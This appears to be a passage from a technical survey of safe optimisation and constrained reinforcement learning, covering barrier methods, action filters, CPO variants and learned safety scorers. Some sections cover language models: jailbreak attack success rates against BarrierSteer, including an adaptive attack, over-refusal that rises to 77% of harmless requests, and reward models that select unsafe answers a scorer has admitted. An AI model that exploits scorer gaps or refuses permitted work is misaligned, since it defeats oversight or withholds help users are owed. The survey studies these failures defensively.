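$$2(x-2)+\frac{\mu}{1-x}=0,\qquad x=1-\frac{\sqrt{1+2\mu}-1}{2}.$$

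With μ = 0.1, the minimum is at about x = 0.952, which is 0.048 inside the boundary. The loss there is 1.098, about 0.1 higher than the loss of 1 at the boundary. The fraction μ/(1 − x) acts as a multiplier and is about 2.1 at this minimum, close to the correct value of 2.

A smaller weight brings the minimum closer to the constrained solution. With μ = 0.01, it moves to 0.995. Classical barrier methods therefore solve a series of problems with ever smaller μ. The minima lie on a curve called the central path, which approaches the solution from inside the boundary. But a smaller μ also makes the barrier steeper, which limits the step size. Near the minimum, gradient descent is stable only for step sizes below about 0.044 when μ = 0.1, and below about 0.005 when μ = 0.01.

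The step size of 0.1 that suited the unconstrained problem is too large with the barrier added. At x = 0.9 the slope is −2.2 + 1 = −1.2, so the next point is 1.02, where the barrier is undefined. A program that evaluates only the gradient formula would continue without an error message. The barrier's gradient changes sign outside the boundary and pushes x further out, so the next step takes x to about 1.72. A run that starts further from the boundary, at x = 0, reaches 0.92 on its third step and leaves the feasible set on its fourth, just as plain gradient descent did. Adding a barrier to the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that training stays inside the feasible set unless something also limits the steps.

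### LB-SGD and the length of a step

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, supply such a limit. They have in mind problems like tuning a factory machine that must never overheat, where the engineer doesn't know the constraint as a formula and can only take noisy measurements of it. Their algorithm, LB-SGD, repeats four steps:

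1. Measure the objective, the constraint and their gradients several times at the current point, and average the results.
2. Estimate the slack −g(x), meaning the room left before a violation, and subtract an allowance for noise.
3. Choose a step short enough that the slack shrinks by at most half.
4. Move down the slope of the barrier loss by that step.

For the third step, the distance moved must not exceed

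$$\frac{\alpha}{2|\theta|+\sqrt{\alpha M}},$$

where α is the slack, θ is the slope of the constraint in the direction of travel and M bounds how quickly that slope can change. In the example, θ is 1 and M is 0, so a move from x = 0.9 can cover at most 0.05 and cannot pass 0.95. LB-SGD has a second cap, based on how sharply the barrier curves near the current point. Here that cap is the tighter of the two and x goes only to about 0.915.

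LB-SGD guarantees that, with a chosen probability such as 99%, every point where it takes a measurement during the run satisfies the constraints. To do this, it divides the permitted 1% chance of failure among all steps and constraints. In a run of 1,000 steps with one constraint, the chance of failure at each step can be at most 0.001%.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The engineer must know a starting point some distance inside the boundary, since otherwise even the first measurement could be unsafe. The objective and constraints must be smooth, with known upper bounds on their slopes and curvature. The noise must have a known scale, and large errors must be very rare. Near the boundary, some direction must lead away from all the nearby constraints at once. Underestimating the curvature voids the guarantee, while overestimating it makes the steps needlessly short. Usmanova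 and colleagues argue that curvature is easier to bound than slope, even for neural networks with smooth activation functions, but they acknowledge that users may overestimate it.

Barrier methods need many measurements. The barrier's gradient divides by the slack, so a small error in the slack matters more as x nears the boundary. Keeping the gradient equally accurate at half the slack takes about 16 times as many measurements. For non-convex problems, LB-SGD needs on the order of ε⁻⁷ measurements to come within ε of meeting the KKT conditions. Without constraints, any method needs at least about ε⁻⁴ in the worst case. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of measurements by 128 with LB-SGD and by at least 16 without constraints. If the engineer can measure only values, not gradients, the count also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is feasible for a controller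 with a few dozen settings but not for a network with billions of parameters.

### Barriers inside policy updates

Most reinforcement-learning methods that use barriers give up this kind of guarantee for speed. Many build on TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy's action probabilities. C-TRPO reshapes this permitted neighbourhood, called the trust region, so that it contains only safe policies. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) takes C-TRPO as its starting point.

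Suppose the cost limit is d and the current policy has a cost of C, leaving a budget of d − C. If an update would use up a fraction r of this budget, C-TRPO's barrier term comes to

$$-r-\log(1-r).$$

This is about 0.005 for a tenth of the budget, 0.19 for half and 1.4 for nine tenths, and it is infinite for the whole. The update must keep a weighted sum of this term and the usual measure of policy change below a fixed amount. An update that leaves the cost unchanged incurs no penalty, however close the policy is to the limit. The ordinary logarithmic barrier penalises closeness itself, which is why it moved the solution from 1 to 0.952. But C-TRPO has to estimate the rise in cost from samples, and a bad estimate can put the real cost over the limit. The formula is then undefined, and the algorithm ignores reward and reduces cost until the policy is safe again.

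Milosevic and colleagues propose C3PO, which replaces the barrier's infinite penalty with a rectified penalty on any rise in cost above a fixed share of the remaining budget. Their experiments set this share at 5%. With a limit of 25, a policy at a cost of 15 can add 0.5 in one update without penalty, and a policy at 23 can add 0.1. If the share were 100%, this would be an ordinary rectified penalty at the limit. C3PO is simpler to run than C-TRPO. Because its penalty is finite, it also works from an unsafe policy, but it does not rule out violations.

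Both methods were tested on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. The table shows the reward at the end of training, with the cost in brackets, for these methods and for two versions of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | Plain multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 (15.0) | 3,019 (13.2) | 3,210 (28.9) | 3,205 (26.2) |
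| HalfCheetah | 2,458 (13.3) | 2,841 (12.1) | 3,033 (23.2) | 3,036 (26.5) |
| Humanoid | 5,389 (1.2) | 5,746 (12.2) | 5,814 (12.7) | 5,877 (20.3) |
| Hopper | 1,674 (9.9) | 1,621 (17.7) | 240 (38.8) | 1,657 (18.6) |
| CarButton | 2.3 (53.4) | 1.1 (34.0) | 0.3 (39.2) | −1.2 (23.8) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (37.9) | 19.3 (23.3) | 9.4 (22.5) | 6.1 (21.8) |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 (5.0) | 29.5 (20.2) | 30.9 (31.7) | 8.1 (33.3) |
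| PointPush | 4.5 (20.2) | 1.0 (25.3) | 0.6 (18.2) | 1.0 (22.8) |

C3PO and C-TRPO each finished within the cost limit on six tasks, the PID multiplier on five and the plain multiplier on four, though some of the misses were tiny. PointGoal is probably the strongest evidence for barriers, because C-TRPO finished within the limit there and earned at least twice the reward of either multiplier method. On HalfCheetah, C3PO left almost half of the permitted cost unused and earned a fifth less reward than the plain multiplier, which also finished within the limit. On CarButton, C3PO finished at more than twice the limit, the highest cost of the four methods.

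Milosevic and colleagues say that C3PO stays feasible for most of training, and they dispute the common view that safety during training lowers the final reward. Their evidence is a set of learning curves, some of which they label as hand-picked. They suggest that a policy that reaches the boundary early may get stuck in a poor local solution, while one that approaches along the central path can keep improving. The HalfCheetah result doesn't fit this explanation very well.

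Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization abbreviates to PCPO, as does the older Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization, which works differently. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a logarithmic barrier with weight 1/τ but straighten it into a line just before the boundary:

$$\varphi_\tau(g)=\begin{cases}-\frac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) & \text{if } g\le-\frac{1}{\tau^2},\\[4pt] \tau g-\frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{1}{\tau^2}+\frac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

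The two pieces meet with the same slope, τ. With τ = 10 in the example, the barrier is logarithmic up to x = 0.99 and linear after that, so the minimum is still at 0.952. But after the bad step to 1.02, the penalty now has a slope of 10 in the right direction, and the next step takes x back to about 0.22. This is a large correction, although in the actual method a trust region limits each update. Because the linear piece limits the push to τ, a τ below the correct multiplier can make the minimum itself unsafe, just as a low cap on a multiplier can.

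Yang and colleagues add a bonus reward near the boundary for actions that strongly affect the cost. The bonus is the same whether an action raises or lowers the cost by a given amount, so the barrier has to steer the agent towards lower cost. They tested the method on four walking and running robots with six seeds, setting each limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. They compared it with methods including TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier and IPO, which uses an ordinary logarithmic barrier. Costs are again in brackets.

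| Task (limit) | Proactive CPO | TRPO with multiplier | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,342 (239) | 1,307 (259) | 1,096 (247) |
| Walker (333) | 3,572 (313) | 2,785 (295) | 3,138 (344) |
| Ant (465) | 3,752 (449) | 3,444 (467) | 3,966 (505) |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747 (432) | 3,303 (515) | 3,835 (476) |

Proactive CPO was the only one of these three to stay within every limit, and it earned more reward than the multiplier each time. The multiplier's reward is very uncertain, though, with a margin of error of about 1,600 on HalfCheetah. The limits are also at least ten times the usual 25, so the results provide little evidence about strict limits. IPO exceeded the limit on three tasks, even though its barrier is infinite at the boundary. A policy can evidently still cross the boundary when costs are estimated and there is no step rule like that of LB-SGD.

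Yang and colleagues also state a theorem that their method has less total violation than Lagrangian methods, and that the gap grows without bound as training continues. This can't be true in general, because a Lagrangian run whose limit never binds may have no violations to reduce.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function leaves the training loss alone. It concerns a system that is already moving, with a state s that changes at a rate F(s) + G(s)u when the controller applies the action u. The engineer chooses a function b that is zero or positive exactly in the safe states. In the form that Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, use, every action must then satisfy

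$$\dot b(s,u)\ge-\alpha\,b(s),$$

where ḃ is the rate at which b changes and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, b may fall quickly. At the boundary, where b = 0, it must not fall at all. Any system that obeys the inequality has b(t) ≥ b(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts in a safe state stays in one.

When the policy proposes an action u₀, the controller solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest action that meets the condition:

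$$\min_u\;\lVert u-u_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla b(s)\cdot\big(F(s)+G(s)u\big)+\alpha\,b(s)\ge 0.$$

If the proposed action already meets the barrier condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Because the filter checks every action, it can protect a robot from the start of training, when the policy is still poor.

Suppose a car is z metres from a wall and approaches it at speed v, which the controller sets directly. The safety function is b = z, and since z falls at the rate v, the condition becomes v ≤ αz. Suppose also that α is 0.5 per second and the policy always outputs 8 metres per second. The filter leaves this speed unchanged until the car is 16 metres from the wall. From there it sets v = 0.5z, so the car slows to 4 metres per second at 8 metres and 1 metre per second at 2 metres, and keeps getting closer to the wall without ever reaching it.

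That conclusion depends on the model of the car in at least three ways:

- The brakes must be strong enough. Following v = 0.5z from 8 metres per second requires a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. If the road is wet and the car can manage only 1.5, it hits the wall at 4 metres per second, although the filter demanded full braking all the way.
- The controller must act often enough. If it resets the speed once a second, the distance halves each time: 16, 8, 4, 2. If it acts only every three seconds, the car covers 24 metres at the first setting and crashes.
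- The equation of motion must be right. If the road slopes and the car rolls 0.5 metres per second faster than commanded, it touches the wall at that speed.

A designer who knows the maximum error can reserve room for it. For instance, requiring v ≤ 0.5z − 0.5 makes up for the slope if the controller can also hold the car back in the last metre. In general, the reserve is the size of the model error times the steepness of the safety function. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, derive a reserve of this form for a robot arm whose dynamics a neural network partly learns. Their filter uses a Lyapunov function instead of a barrier. This function must shrink over time, which keeps the arm stable. Their worst-case bound on its steepness is about 600, so a small error in the learned dynamics could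 require a large reserve. They also show that in some states no torque immediately affects the function. In those states, the filter has a solution only if the arm's own motion already meets the condition.

### Barriers in text generation

Two works from 2026 apply control barrier functions or closely related methods to language models. Both use a learned classifier in place of the distance to the wall, because neither has an equation for harm.

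BarrierSteer, the method of Tran and colleagues, works on hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token, or word fragment, it produces. They collected hidden states from safe and unsafe answers and trained small neural networks to give positive values for the safe states and negative values for the unsafe ones. They labelled every token of an unsafe answer as unsafe, including any harmless opening words. During generation, the method treats the change in the hidden state from one token to the next as a velocity. If that change violates the barrier condition, the method replaces it with the nearest change that satisfies the condition. This correction has a closed-form solution and takes about 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on a small model.

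Unlike the car, a language model that has just read a hostile prompt may start outside the safe region. BarrierSteer therefore acts largely as a recovery mechanism. Its condition requires the violation to shrink by a fraction α per token. In the main experiments α was 0.01, so a violation could take about 70 tokens to halve in the idealised dynamics. Even so, the success rate of attacks fell from 51% to 0.8% on Ministral-8B and from 19.5% to zero on Gemma-2-9B. The test used 80 held-out harmful requests, but all nine types of attack had also supplied training data.

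Tran and colleagues then tried an attack that adapts to the defence and that they hadn't used in training. It succeeded 19.6% of the time on Ministral-8B, compared with 74% without the defence. On Gemma-2-9B it still succeeded 53% of the time, down from 70%, with large differences between runs. These results are consistent with their theorem, which guarantees that hidden states stay in or move towards the region the classifiers learned if the local approximation of the dynamics is good. The theorem doesn't guarantee that text generated from that region is harmless, and Tran and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on how well the learned barriers capture the intended safety property.

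A stronger correction helps against the adaptive attack but makes the model considerably less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%. The model also refused 77% of harmless requests in a test of over-refusal, up from 29%, and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems had already dropped from 24.9% to 13.0% at the weaker setting, though some rival steering methods lowered that score too.

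Combining 14 barriers, each trained on a different category of risk, reduced the rate of harmful answers on Qwen2-1.5B from 22.8% to 0.9%. A single barrier reduced it to 4.7% on average. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who runs their own copy can leave the correction out.

An ordinary control barrier function lets the state come as close to the boundary as it likes, which leaves no room for error. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, use a barrier Lyapunov function to keep a fixed distance. If b is the gap between a toxicity score and its threshold, and ε is the margin to preserve, one version of their function is

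$$V(b)=\log\frac{b}{b-\varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 0.1, V is about 0.4 at b = 0.3, about 2.4 at b = 0.11, and infinite at the margin. The controller must make V decay towards the value it has at a chosen comfortable distance. Singh and colleagues prove that b then never falls below that distance or its own starting value, whichever is lower.

The proof concerns an idealised transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The idealised version has layers that form a continuous flow, and the controller can push on the first token as hard as necessary at every instant. Real models have separate layers and generate text by sampling, which the proof leaves out. Singh and colleagues say that their guarantees apply to the idealised model and the toxicity score, not to a deployed language model. They tested the idea in a simulation with two tokens and a threshold gap of at most 0.5.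 In 150 trials, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary control barrier function. No trial crossed the boundary under either method, but 1.3% breached the margin that the theorem protects. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the simulation updates the controller at intervals, as with the car that resets its speed too rarely.

The theorem also requires a safe starting point, much as LB-SGD does. It gives no guarantee for prompts that begin inside the margin or move towards it too fast, and prompts designed to produce toxic text are the most likely to do either.

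## Projecting actions and policy updates back to the safe set

A filter based on a control barrier function replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that meets its condition. This is a projection, which works for any safe set whose nearest point a program can compute. In the one-dimensional example, projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and moves x back to 1 if the step went past it. The fourth step from x = 0 would end at 1.181, so the projection moves x to 1, where it stays. The projected x never exceeds 1, and the method has no multiplier or barrier weight to tune.

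At x = 1, each training step moves x to 1.2 and the projection moves it back to 1. Dividing this correction of 0.2 by the step size of 0.1 gives 2, the correct multiplier. Projection therefore yields the multiplier anew at each step, whereas a Lagrangian method has to build it up from past violations.

This simple version is rarely available in reinforcement learning, because nobody can write down which parameters of a neural network produce a safe policy. Researchers instead project individual actions, using a model of each action's effects, or project policy updates, using a local approximation of the cost.

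### Correcting one action at a time

When the policy proposes an action u in state s, the filter executes the solution of

$$\min_{\tilde u}\;\tfrac12\lVert\tilde u-u\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tilde u\in U_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

For a single linear limit, a·ũ ≤ m, the solution is

$$\tilde u=u-\max\Big(0,\frac{a\cdot u-m}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\Big)\,a.$$

Suppose a robot has two motors and overloads its battery unless u₁ + 2u₂ ≤ 4. The policy proposes (3, 2), a load of 7, which is 3 over the limit. Here a = (1, 2) and ‖a‖² = 5, so the filter subtracts 3/5 of (1, 2) and executes (2.4, 0.8), a load of exactly 4. A proposal of (1, 1) would pass unchanged.

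The nearest safe action may not be the best one. If reward depended only on the second motor, the robot should switch off the first and keep the second at 2, which also gives a load of 4. The filter instead cuts the second motor to 0.8.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) counts an action as safe only if some policy can keep the system within its limits at all later times. The car approaching a wall, for example, needs a next position that is clear and a speed there from which it can still stop. Finding the safe actions takes a model of how the system moves and a bound on the disturbances. A safety guarantee also requires that at least one safe action exists in the current state and that the safe set is convex, which makes the nearest point unique.

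Without such a model, the filter has to learn the limit from data. The Safety Layer, a method from 2018, fits one linear constraint to past experience and applies the formula above. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Linrui Zhang, Qin Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on six simulated tasks. For a running robot with a speed limit, it reduced the share of unsafe steps after training from 95% to 13%. In a navigation task with hazards, the share fell only from 5.4% to 5.2%. A method with a Lagrange multiplier had fewer violations than the Safety Layer on four of the six tasks. Linrui Zhang and colleagues attribute the Safety Layer's poor results to errors in the linear model and to the filter looking only one step ahead.

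### Correcting a policy update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) applies the limit to the whole policy each time it changes. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, keep each update inside TRPO's trust region and choose the parameter change Δ that solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\;g_r\cdot\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)-d+g_c\cdot\Delta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\le\delta.$$

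Here g_r and g_c are the gradients of reward and cost, d is the cost limit, and H measures how strongly a parameter change alters the policy's behaviour. The cost condition uses a linear approximation and requires the current excess over the limit plus the predicted change in cost to be at most zero.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each policy update into two steps. The method first improves reward as much as possible within the trust region, ignoring cost. It then projects the result onto the nearest policy that meets the approximated cost limit.

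An example with two parameters shows the difference. Let the trust region be a circle of radius 1, the reward gradient (1, 1) and the cost gradient (1, 0), and let the policy's cost be 0.2 below its limit. CPO moves by (0.2, 0.98), for a predicted reward gain of 1.18. Projection-based CPO first moves by (0.71, 0.71) and then projects this step to (0.2, 0.71), for a predicted gain of 0.91. If the current policy is within the limit and both methods measure distance in the same way, the projected step always satisfies CPO's constraints, so CPO's predicted gain is at least as large.

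The methods also recover differently from a violation. If the policy in the example is 2 above the limit, no step of length 1 can bring it back. CPO takes the longest permitted step towards lower cost, (−1, 0), and leaves reward out of that update. Projection-based CPO moves by (−2, 0.71). Under the approximation, this returns the policy to the limit in one update, but the step has length 2.1 and ends well outside the trust region, where the approximation is less reliable.

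Both methods can violate the limit even from a safe policy, because they treat the cost as linear when it is not. Suppose the cost is x², the limit is 1 and x is 0.5. The linear approximation at that point is 0.25 + (x − 0.5), which allows x to rise to 1.25, where the true cost is 1.56. A small trust region reduces this error but does not remove it. Both methods also estimate the cost and its gradient from a limited number of episodes run with the old policy, which may visit different states from the new one. CPO shortens a proposed step until the estimated cost meets the limit, but this check uses the same samples and so is subject to the same errors.

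Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the damage from one exact CPO update:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the largest average change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. Projection-based CPO has the same bound when it starts from a safe policy, and a looser one otherwise. The bound can be very weak. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing.

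A stricter version of the update would guarantee that the policy stays within the limit, but its updates are too small to be practical. Achiam and colleagues instead build in a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost at each time step. In their experiments, this almost made up for the approximation errors.

### How the update methods compare in practice

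In those experiments, simulated robots had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit for most of training. A version with a Lagrange multiplier usually met the limit by the end, but its cost rose sharply before then. In one case, this happened after about 350 iterations, when a four-legged robot learned to run and the multiplier could not adjust fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simpler tasks but greatly reduced the reward.

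Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues report that their method, projection-based CPO, had on average 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than its rivals on two robot tasks and two traffic tasks. The later *Case Study* from OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, confirms the lower cost but not the higher reward. In its tests, projection-based CPO had lower costs than CPO but also earned less reward. The study covers four methods on four tasks, with 10 million steps of training and five random seeds. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and CPO earned the most reward, but their costs fluctuated considerably, especially with the multiplier. P3O, which adds a rectified penalty to PPO, earned slightly less than the multiplier version and exceeded the limit in a smaller share of episodes.

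The smaller predicted gain in the two-parameter example may be part of the reason. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also criticises projection methods as too conservative to be useful. However, OmniSafe left out all results more than three standard deviations from the mean, which could hide the rare, severe violations that matter most for safety.

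Sun and colleagues tested CPO on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. For one task they list identical results for CPO and P3O, which is probably an error. On the remaining seven, CPO stayed within the limit on four and exceeded it by at most 5.3 on the other three. PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier stayed within the limit on three, and its highest cost was 46.9. P3O, which looked cautious in OmniSafe's tests, reached a cost of 286 with a simulated humanoid. These figures come from a single training run per method and task, so they are only a rough guide. CPO also took 22–32% longer to run, because it has to work with the matrix H.

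### Putting the filter in the environment or in the policy

An action filter does not determine how the policy should learn from corrected actions. Markgraf and colleagues compare two approaches. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm gets the proposed action and its outcome, but no information that the filter intervened. The second treats the filter as the last layer of the policy, and training differentiates through it to calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one.

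In theory, the best achievable reward is the same either way. For some algorithms with random policies, such as A2C, the individual training updates are also identical. The choice matters for algorithms like TD3, whose policy always picks the same action in a given state. TD3 trains a critic, a network that predicts future reward from a state and an action, and uses the slope of the critic's prediction to improve the policy.

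A problem called action aliasing arises here. In the two-motor example, the proposals (2.5, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 4) all become (2.4, 0.8). They lead to the same next state and reward, so a perfect critic gives them the same value and has zero slope along the direction (1, 2). Differentiating through the filter doesn't help, because the derivative of the projection is the matrix I − aaᵀ/‖a‖², and multiplying it by a gives zero. Either way, the policy gets no signal to move its proposal back towards the safe set.

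Suppose the reward is highest at (1, 1), which is inside the limit, and falls with the squared distance from that point. A policy that starts by proposing (3, 2) can move only parallel to the boundary, so it ends up proposing (1.8, 2.6). The filter turns this into (1.2, 1.4), the best action on the boundary. The policy never reaches (1, 1), although that action is safe and has a higher reward. Where two limits meet in a corner, the gradient can vanish in both directions, which stops learning.

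A filter in the environment suffers less from this in practice, because a real critic's errors may leave some gradient for the policy to follow. The usual remedy there is a reward penalty, w‖u − ũ‖², that grows with the size of the correction. When the filter is in the policy, one remedy is to add the same distance to the policy's loss, which pulls proposals to the boundary but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future corrections and can also draw the policy into the interior.

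The experiments tested the options with TD3 on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering past obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives the average total reward, where values closer to zero are better. The last two columns show the best result across all remedies and four values of the weight w.

| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | Environment, with penalty | Policy, with remedy |
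|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse on three tasks without a remedy, partly because some runs failed to converge, but it was best on three with one. However, the last two columns look better than they should because the remedy and weight were chosen by the final result. Differentiating through the filter also took about 3 to 12 times as much computing. The simpler arrangement therefore seems the better starting point unless computing is plentiful and the extra reward matters.

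### What a filtered policy has learned

A robot may have an unsafe policy even if a filter always keeps it within its limit. In the two-motor example, the policy's final proposal of (1.8, 2.6) has a load of 7, the same as its first proposal. Training has improved the executed action, but the policy would be just as dangerous without the filter as it was before training.

Markgraf and colleagues counted how often the filter corrected the policy in each test episode. With the filter in the environment and no penalty, the TD3 quadrotor policy needed 194 corrections per episode, apparently at almost every step. A penalty with weight 2 reduced this to 46. For A2C on the pendulum, a weight of only 0.1 reduced corrections from 170 to 1 and improved the reward considerably.

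The penalty does not always work. In the navigation task, where the best safe route runs close to the obstacles, a penalty weight of 1 raised A2C's corrections from 57 to 100 and lowered its reward from −19 to −50. In the building task, the same weight eliminated TD3's corrections but lowered its reward from −16 to −23.

Even with a count of zero, we would not fully know what happens when the filter is switched off. The filter keeps the system in safe states throughout training, so a single unsafe action without it could lead to states the policy has never encountered. The direct test is to train an agent with a filter and then run it without one. Neither Markgraf and colleagues nor Linrui Zhang and colleagues report such a test.

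The nearest substitute is an experiment in which Linrui Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately and together. The method trains the policy with a rectified penalty on predicted future cost, then uses a filter to correct its actions. On the task with the speed limit, an agent with neither part broke the limit in 95% of test steps. The rate was 39% with the filter alone, 5% with the penalty alone and 0.6% with both. The agent with only the penalty had no filter during the test, so its 5% rate reflects what the policy itself had learned. However, the agents were trained separately, so the results do not show how the combined agent would behave without its filter.

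On a quadrotor task, correction alone brought violations below 1%, but the agent earned a reward of 212, compared with 242 for the full method. Combining constrained training with a filter looks sensible when the filter might fail or somebody might remove it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar advice for physical systems, which often need safeguards during both training and deployment.

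### A fixed penalty, a multiplier and a projection on one task

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compares the main approaches on simulated heating and ventilation. Every five minutes, a controller sets the airflow and heating in a commercial building, aiming to keep each zone within a comfortable temperature range while limiting energy use and carbon emissions. The score is a weighted sum of comfort loss (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2), and lower is better.

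They first used a planner that predicts the next temperature and searches for the cheapest action, with no learned policy. One version treated the temperature range as a hard limit, and another added a rectified penalty for leaving it. On 30 training scenarios, a penalty weight of 100,000 gave the same score as the hard limit. With a weight of 3,000 the score was 7.5% worse, and with 1,000 the planner did almost nothing to maintain comfort. These results fit the rule that a rectified penalty works once its coefficient exceeds the correct multiplier.

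Chen and colleagues estimate that multiplier at about 0.15 in the units of the score, a quarter of the actual comfort weight. If the comfort weight had been below 0.15, the softer limit would have been better, by up to 28% in their calculations. The multiplier also varies between buildings. A penalty weight of 10,000 worked best on the training scenarios, but it scored 3.9% worse on 48 new buildings than the hard limit, which has no weight to tune.

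They then trained policies with PPO in three ways. The fixed-penalty version used the competition's score. The Lagrangian version raised the weight on comfort whenever the average comfort loss in training exceeded a threshold. The projection version replaced each proposed combination of airflow and heating with the nearest one that the temperature model predicted to be comfortable. The table shows the total loss on four held-out scenarios, with the comfort part in brackets, both in thousandths per step.

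| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Multiplier | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 150,000 | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Projection met the comfort requirement from the start, so its policy could learn to save energy early in training. The other two methods first had to learn to keep the building comfortable. By 3 million steps, the multiplier method had the lowest total loss, but its comfort loss was still about 12 times that of projection. Its multiplier was still rising at 50 in one run and 61 in the other, because the policy met the comfort threshold only when the simulated building was almost empty.

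The projected policy got worse after about 1.3 million steps in both runs, entirely because of higher energy use and emissions. Chen and colleagues have not found the cause. They suggest that PPO attributes the reward to the action the policy proposed, although the building receives the corrected one. Action aliasing could also be responsible, since their reward did not penalise the size of the correction.

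The policy trained with the fixed penalty never learned to meet the requirement, even though the penalty's weight was four times the estimated multiplier. Chen and colleagues suspect the signal was too weak because all zones shared one reward, which made each zone's violation hard to pick out.

The results up to 400,000 steps come from three seeds, and the later ones from only two runs per method. On the competition's hidden buildings, the policies from 1.2 million steps ranked in the same order as in the table, with scores of 0.035 for the multiplier, 0.050 for the projection and 0.059 for the fixed penalty. The planner with a hard limit scored 0.012, far better than any of them.

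Both the planner and the projection rely on a model that predicts temperature from airflow and heating. If the model is wrong, the real temperature can leave the comfortable range even when the predicted temperature stays within it. The actions that keep each zone comfortable form a simple polygon. Projection becomes approximate or computationally demanding when the safe actions form an irregular set, or when the requirement concerns distant or random outcomes. Chen and colleagues conclude that a penalty is the only option when no model links actions to the outcome.

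## Checking the measure that defines the boundary

The projected heating controller kept the building comfortable only to the extent that its temperature model was accurate. Multipliers, barriers and filters also depend on a measurement. With language models, the measurement usually comes from a scorer, a learned model whose output stands in for the true safety judgement. Random scorer mistakes would mostly add noise, but mistakes that the objective rewards do more damage because selection or training then favours the answers that the scorer gets wrong.

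The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* samples several answers and returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times learned cost. Since the expected cost never rises as λ grows, a binary search on a small set of prompts finds the λ that meets the cost limit. But the proof takes the learned cost model as given, so it limits that model's average output and not the actual harm, a difference that is easy to overlook.

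### Contamination and amplification

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a similar pipeline with a hard filter. The pipeline samples N answers to a prompt, discards those that a safety scorer rates below a threshold, and returns the remaining answer that a separate reward model rates highest. It involves no training, which makes the failure easier to isolate.

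The true feasible set contains the answers that are actually safe. The measured feasible set contains the answers that the scorer admits. Let B be the set of answers that are unsafe but admitted. Wachi and colleagues speak of safety hacking when the pipeline returns an answer from B. They separate two causes:

- Contamination is the presence of unsafe answers among the admitted ones. It depends only on the scorer and the model that writes the answers.
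- Amplification is the extra chance of returning an unsafe answer because the reward model ranks such answers highly.

If the pipeline picked an admitted answer at random, sampling more answers would not make an unsafe choice more likely. The reward model changes this. Suppose that each sample has a probability of 0.01 of being an unsafe admitted answer that outscores every safe one. A single such sample in the batch is enough to win. The probability that none of the N samples is of this kind is 0.99ᴺ, so

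$$P(\text{unsafe answer returned})\ge 1-0.99^N.$$

This is about 0.63 for 100 samples and 0.99 for 500.

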